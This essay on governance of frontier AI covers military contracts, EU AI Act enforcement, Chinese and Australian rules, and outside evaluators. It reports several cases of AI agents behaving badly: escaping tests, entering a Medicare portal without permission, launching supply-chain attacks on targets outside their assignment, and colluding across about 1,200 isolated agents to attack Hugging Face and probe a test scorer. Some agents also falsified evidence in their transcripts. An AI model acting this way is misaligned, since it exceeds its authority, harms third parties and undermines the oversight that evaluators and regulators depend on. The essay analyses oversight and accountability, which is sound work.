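OpenAI says its contract bars the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions about people automatically, as in a social credit system. Yet the contract also allows use for all lawful purposes, and the wording OpenAI published ties the limits on surveillance and weapons largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. The weapons clause, for example, applies where law, regulation or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its policies.

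After criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI within days added language barring deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

To enforce the limits, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems on them and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a model in a data centre can't be built into a weapon that must work without a connection. Cloud-only access helps, but a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

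If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more technical control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had. OpenAI can update a classifier while the Pentagon is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not change its model after handing it over. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI's safety systems would seem to "manipulate" a product at least as much as Claude's training did. The Pentagon was willing to accept them, which suggests that it objected mainly to Anthropic deciding which lawful uses to forbid.

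In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a longer list of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, to put AI on its classified networks. Anthropic wasn't on the list. It never gave up the two limits, but they apply only to Claude. The Pentagon mostly got what it wanted by buying from Anthropic's competitors.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google's own staff imposed a limit on its military work. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to get out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

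The Pentagon did not punish Google, and the work continued with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledges on weapons and surveillance. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't list any forbidden uses.

In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement letting the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of employees had urged the company to refuse such work.

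Staff pressure probably worked in 2018 because Maven was a small contract and Google badly wanted to keep its machine-learning researchers. By 2026 the military market was much larger, and any company considering refusal could see what had happened to Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they signed it in a personal capacity, and their employers kept selling to the military.

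### Should a supplier be able to restrict lawful use?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, so elected officials and the law should decide what the military may do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work.

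This argument is strong on who should command the armed forces, but Anthropic had little control over operations. It could not see or stop what the military was doing with Claude. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object, and Michael identified no attempt to interfere. Michael's better evidence is a December 2025 meeting at which, he says, Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. If the meeting went as he describes, the Pentagon had a good reason to want different terms or a different supplier, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for permission.

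But the government could get a different supplier without calling Anthropic a threat. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would still leave Claude in products that contractors sell to the military. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. Even if she was wrong, the problem justifies an exclusion limited to military work, which is roughly what survives under § 4713. It doesn't justify the order to civilian agencies or the ban on doing business with Anthropic.

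Limiting AI to "all lawful uses" also restricts its use in weapons less than it seems to, because the Pentagon largely sets those rules itself. No American statute generally bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't always require a person to approve each strike.

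Government agencies have bought location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. The practical limit on this kind of surveillance used to be labour. If an analyst needs ten minutes to study one person's records, studying a million people's records would take one analyst about 83 working years. A model could do it in days, and no new law would be needed. Anthropic's worry about gaps in the law is therefore well founded. OpenAI added a clause on purchased data, which suggests that it saw the same gap.

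Anthropic's claim to know Claude's reliability is also plausible, because companies rarely criticize their own product to a customer with $200 million to spend. But the claim supports the ban on autonomous weapons more than the ban on mass surveillance. Poor reliability is a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons for now, though better models could remove that reason. Mass surveillance would be objectionable even if Claude did it perfectly, so that ban rests mostly on Anthropic's values. The Pentagon can also test reliability itself, and might know more than Anthropic about what a weapon needs.

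The simplest argument for the developer is that a company may refuse to sell. Both courts accept this in principle. The main challenge to it is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. The president did not try to use the Act to remove an AI model's usage terms, and no court has decided whether he could.

In practice, a company's right to refuse depends on whether it can afford to. Anthropic told Lin that the government's full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, including at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. It survived comfortably, partly because she suspended most of the measures within a month, and by November it was worth more than $1 trillion on the stock market. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors would have been in serious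 trouble long before the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, and would probably have signed.

### Should Congress decide instead?

A third position is that legislators should settle these questions by statute, rather than leaving them to a defence secretary or a chief executive to decide in a contract. A statute would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid a ban by changing companies, and it would also bind the next president. It would answer the government's democratic objection, since elected legislators would have set the limit.

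Congress has had chances to act. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress also made little use of its existing oversight power over Anthropic's designation. Hegseth's letters left out the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires, and the committees did not ask for it.

Until Congress acts, a "lawful use" standard leaves the Pentagon to decide how AI is deployed. A developer's limit is a poor substitute for a statute because the developer can trade it away in the next negotiation, but it does make the government argue for the use it wants. Because Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had to defend its demand in open court. Google's agreement, by contrast, is classified, and its terms are known only from press reports.

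Congress could write rules on both uses into the defence bill it passes every year. One Senate proposal would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents. Those reports could give legislators better evidence of how reliable the models are in military use, but the proposal would not change who decides which uses are permitted.

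## What can other countries decide?

The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic because it was a large customer and part of the government that regulates the company. Other governments have less. They can keep a frontier model out of their own markets, but they can't reliably make a foreign developer supply one, or even find out what its models have done. Among them, the European Union has the most leverage because it has about 450 million consumers and a law written partly for frontier models.

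### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are above the EU threshold.

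Article 55 of the Act gives these companies four extra duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them, and protect the models and their hardware from attackers.

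The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No major Chinese developer is on the list.

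Meta still has to obey the Act. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

### Europe can block a launch

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU. If Larkfield offers to fix a problem with Heron, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. Larkfield could not then delete the promise, although it can delete promises in its own safety framework.

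Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials testing a model can ask for its weights and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging, which would stop Larkfield from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. Suppose a whistleblower shows the AI Office, four days before Heron's European launch, that Larkfield skipped its cyber tests. The Commission could order Larkfield not to launch there. Larkfield might argue in court that the regulation is only supposed to supply procedural details, and that the articles of the Act that the regulation relies on don't mention emergency orders. Even if the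 court upheld the order, Larkfield could launch Heron everywhere else.

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous financial year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% maximum to them too. If Larkfield took in $40 billion last year, it could owe up to $1.2 billion, as much as it would lose from three months of delay. That is a serious deterrent, unlike California's $1 million, though a maximum based on last year's revenue is low for a company that is growing very fast.

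### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor models after launch. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

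On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a legal duty to report doesn't help much in those cases.

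In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It has not publicly restricted or fined a frontier developer under the Act.

Any case will have to address whether the Act applies to these incidents, which happened during tests, because it exempts models used for research before they go on the market. But the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly covers risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems strong for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, but weaker for one that no European customer could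 yet buy. A court might have to decide whether the Act covers a model of the second kind at all.

The Commission may also be slow. It opened its first case under its law on online platforms, against X, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. Christoph thinks the AI Office has too few staff for its task and cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. These would make it less dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

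### Does the European market change models built elsewhere?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that EU rules often spread abroad because companies would rather sell one product everywhere than make a separate version for Europe. This depends on how hard a separate version is to make. Larkfield trains Heron only once, so a European rule about training affects every customer. But Larkfield can switch off a feature for European users with a few lines of code.

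The AI Act has produced some changes. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta committed to watermarking or similar tools, that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, and that Microsoft changed its internal governance. These changes mostly affect transparency and paperwork. There is no clear public example of the Act leading a developer to remove a dangerous skill from a model or delay a frontier launch worldwide.

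Older laws have had more visible effects. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. The order worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could meet the demands cheaply.

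Some companies instead withhold products from Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, did not allow companies and individuals based in the EU to use the models directly. This let Meta avoid some European legal risk without changing the models. The EU clearly has some influence through its market, but the evidence of that influence is much stronger for privacy and labelling than for dangerous capabilities.

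### Five months without Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, most of which were American. By early May, European Commission officials had met with the company four or five times without getting access. European banks and regulators could not assess the danger themselves, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by offering European partners its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

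Washington also opposed wider access, on security grounds, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. After Commission officials visited San Francisco in late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This was its first offer outside the United States and Britain, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026). But the two sides still had to agree on conditions, and the EU had to arrange a secure way to use the model. Less than two weeks later, the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5, the newer version.

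ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, just over five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months in cyber capabilities, ENISA may have lost most of the head start that Glasswing was supposed to give defenders.

In May a Commission spokesman said the EU would use the enforcement powers that would take effect in August to get access if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Access came soon after those powers took effect, although Anthropic had offered it two months before they did. The threat of enforcement might have encouraged the offer, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because Washington and the EU's own preparations caused some of it.

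### When Washington cuts off foreign users

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses Heron to find security holes in its systems, and the US Commerce Department orders Larkfield to exclude foreigners, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The hospital loses Heron that evening. A French court could perhaps award damages, unless the contract excuses Larkfield for obeying its own government, but it could not realistically make Larkfield break American export law. The AI Act doesn't help either, because the Commission can restrict a model or make it safer but can't force a developer to sell one.

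During the June suspension, the Commission could only protest. Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration and said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (translated from News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). She also said that Europe should develop its own AI and rely less on single companies or foreign countries, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026).

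A cut-off would probably do limited economic damage for now. PYMNTS cites a European Central Bank survey in which 70% of firms used AI but only 7% used it intensively. The damage would be greater if European firms came to depend on AI as they depend on cloud computing. The Lyon hospital could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own servers, but that model would be behind the most capable ones and would probably come from a Chinese developer.

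European and American orders could also conflict. If the Commission demanded Heron's weights for testing while the Commerce Department forbade Larkfield to send them abroad, Larkfield would have to break European or American law or leave the European market. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so the Commission would have to expect retaliation if it tried to enforce its demand.

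It is unclear whether the American review framework lets developers show unreleased models to foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested Fable 5 before launch, but the White House had not yet finished the framework. Because the framework and the list of "trusted partners" are secret, a foreign government cannot tell whether it would be eligible for early access. Even an eligible government may need American approval to learn about a danger to its own networks.

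### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this in September, and Parliament questioned OpenAI in October.

Australia had no statute written for such a case. In December 2025 its government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of mandatory rules for high-risk AI. Its privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal data it holds, but that duty would fall on the agency running the portal, which may not have known about the breach. Computer-crime law bans unauthorised access, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, which is difficult if nobody at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal.

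Australia's Parliament can summon people who are in the country, but it can't force an executive to fly in from San Francisco. The largest fine it can impose on a company for contempt is A$25,000. OpenAI still had good reason to answer questions because it wants Australian customers, but that gives Parliament little control over how much the company discloses.

Australia could pass a law requiring developers to report any intrusion by their models within days, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. It could also exclude a company from government contracts or block its services. The Italian case suggests that even one country can get a developer to make cheap changes this way. If the changes were expensive, a developer might prefer to lose a market of about 28 million people. Australia would probably do better by adopting the same reporting rules as the EU and other countries, so that a developer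 could not avoid them by leaving one small market. Even then, Virkkunen's experience suggests that officials would learn of some incidents from newspapers.

### China registers public AI services before launch

China's government has more control over public AI launches than any Western government. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most chatbots, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model usually goes through a simpler local registration. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

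The law calls this a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because regulators examine and test the service before they accept it. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks they look for, beginning with content that undermines state power or the socialist system and including discrimination and privacy violations. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

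These tests mainly cover what a model says. If Larkfield applied to launch Heron in China, regulators would probably pay more attention to Heron's answers about Chinese politics than to its ability to break into a network. China's system shows that a state can require approval before launch without stopping its AI industry, but it is weak evidence about whether such approval would catch the dangers that worry Western safety researchers.

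The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. So a company that only publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download doesn't clearly need to register, though it does need to register a public chatbot in China that runs on the same model. This leaves the kind of release that is hardest to reverse outside the main approval process. The government could still stop a release informally, since every large Chinese developer depends on its goodwill.

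Chinese content rules can affect users abroad. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, often avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre even when people ran it on their own computers. Within a month, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them.

### The US–China dialogue

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it has taken place.

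The dialogue gives neither government any authority over the other's developers, but the incident channel could still be useful. If Heron broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick call from Washington might stop Chinese officials from mistaking the break-in for an American attack. But Larkfield would first have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. In the Australian case, about three months passed before the affected government knew.

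## What can outside evaluators see and change?

European and Australian officials learned of some incidents late because they depended on what developers noticed and chose to report. Outside evaluators can reduce that dependence by examining models and companies directly. These evaluators include government bodies such as Britain's AISI, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial firms. The developer usually decides whether to give them access and how much to show them.

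### What each kind of access can show

| What Larkfield gives the evaluator | What the evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account | What a customer, or an attacker posing as one, can get Heron to do | Whether Heron failed because it lacks a skill or because a classifier blocked it |
| Heron with its safeguards off | How dangerous Heron would be if the safeguards failed | How Larkfield's own staff use Heron, and what happened in training |
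| Internal documents and logs | Whether Larkfield's public claims match its records | Anything Larkfield did not record or hand over |
| Staff and offices | Why Larkfield made its decisions, and where its records have gaps | Deception by people who coordinate their stories |

Testing the model alone can miss rare failures. If Heron stays within its authorised targets in all of 100 test runs, its true rate of straying could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would allow up to 30,000 intrusions over a million customer tasks. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Logs of Heron's actions inside Larkfield help with both problems because they cover far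 more tasks, all of them real.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much an audit can prove. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4. The report called level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

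Many of its authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, so they benefit if demand for audits grows. They still make a convincing case for examining the whole company, because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audit of Heron in March may reveal little about the version Larkfield sells in April.

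### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted to its Glasswing partners. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

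Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and that range applies only to a network with no active defenders.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood says AISI had early access to the model, but the public record does not show when AISI's tests began or when Anthropic learned the results. Anthropic announced the model and the restrictions together on 7 April, and there is no public sign that AISI's findings changed either one.

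The test was still useful as a check on Anthropic, which had described its own product as too dangerous to sell widely, a claim that is also good advertising. AISI, which has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this model was a step up from earlier frontier models.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI published its findings on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the launch. AISI had tested the model in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government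 tests* (2026).

In AISI's test, Astra went beyond its authorised target more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement had suggested the opposite, because in OpenAI's own test Sol had often done so and Astra never had. The two tests measured different situations, so both results may be correct. But a hospital that read only the announcement would have concluded that Astra was much safer than Sol.

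Socket, which sells software security, points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI disclosed independent findings of this kind in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model, but not in the announcement. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, so it knew of such behaviour by 3 September at the latest. Six days later it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

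The record doesn't show when AISI first had access to Astra, or whether its findings changed the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, but gives Astra's Critical rating as the reason. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly over a similar fault, but attributed the decision to internal tests.

The dates are clearer for an earlier AISI test of models including GPT-5.6 Sol. The test began on 25 July, when OpenAI was already selling Sol. OpenAI later disclosed that AISI told it nine days later, on 3 August, that some models had gone beyond the permitted targets. Two of the 19 cases involved Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

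### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI did not find until four days later that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. Some were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and others were running an internal model.

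OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the agents' messages and in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

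The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They arrived on 29 July and wrote a private report with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August to answer these questions. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 August and gave them a fuller set. They had no power to demand any of this, but a company that wants a credible report has a reason to fix gaps that investigators would otherwise mention in it.

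Their findings also have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt describes some of it as wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Agents had also falsified small parts of the evidence itself, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

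OpenAI chose the period and the seven questions that the outside evaluators could study. The investigation left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without the training data, evaluators would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had accidentally taught its models to cheat.

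METR published the report on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced its two-week pause in training models for release. The investigators had given OpenAI their private reports before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that those reports caused the pause.

### Who pays, and who decides what to publish?

METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts free use of the models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. It could therefore survive losing any one developer's goodwill, but it couldn't do the same work without access to the models.

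In METR's report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private report had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this for themselves.

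Commercial evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. It therefore appears not to meet AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed that document.

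According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Weeks earlier, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without such control. Both companies disputed this account. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, a reasonable fear when the same few organisations work for several developers. But a detail such as how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

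If Larkfield ends an evaluator's access, the evaluator can say so publicly and test the public version of Heron, but it generally can't force Larkfield to restore access. AISI has no statutory power to demand a model either. The EU's AI Office has that power, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, though a developer there could still change auditors.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September and announced the main terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged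 documents or model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are clearly better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, and they seem close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by level 2.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is still working out the arrangement with Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will run several kinds of tests. Anthropic argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work before they get more freedom. That may be true, but it also lets Anthropic decide when an evaluator can criticise it freely.

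On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of the August risk report's sections on misaligned behaviour and automated research. METR had already reviewed Anthropic reports before the embedded arrangement began, so these reviews are weak evidence of what the new access has added.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators:

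| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Access as agreed with OpenAI, with the monitoring study only preliminarily agreed |
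| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms restrict what an embedded evaluator can publish and whom they can freely talk to. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield tells an evaluator that Heron's monitoring was off for two weeks. The evaluator could publish this only if Larkfield formally confirmed it or the evaluator found independent proof. If Larkfield refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the engineer was not on Larkfield's approved list, the evaluator would have to involve Larkfield before having a substantive conversation with her.

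An employee interviewed by outside evaluators might keep quiet. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, staff interviews would be less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

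Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

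He is right about the pledge, since employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. The pilot could still produce important evidence, because the four evaluators will see unreleased models and training records that outsiders normally don't see. None appears to have published a report from the pilot by early December. If Apollo began its four months when OpenAI announced the pilot, it will finish in mid-March 2027.

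### Does publicity discipline developers?

One view is that outside testing already restrains developers, because no company wants a respected evaluator to publish something embarrassing about its model. The other is that evaluators only inform decisions that the developer makes alone. The second view fits OpenAI's description of independent tests as a supplement to those it runs under its own framework.

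Publicity has had some effect on what developers disclose. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more data when they pointed out gaps, and Anthropic's terms for METR became much more generous in the ten days after 5 October, during which Reuters reported on the dispute. Outside tests have also led to changes in models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits AISI and the US testing centre with "concrete improvements in our systems", some of them through work on safeguards against biological misuse.

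There is much less evidence that an outside finding has delayed or blocked a release. The public record contains no evidence that AISI's results changed the launch of Mythos Preview or Astra. METR published its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI first released the model to partners, so the public learned the results only after OpenAI had made its decision. Evaluators could still influence a developer without leaving a public record. For example, if Larkfield fixes a fault in Heron because it expects AISI to find it, AISI will have no fault to report.

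Outside findings can also give regulators and courts evidence to act on. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If his count is right, METR's August investigation covered a small part of the problem.

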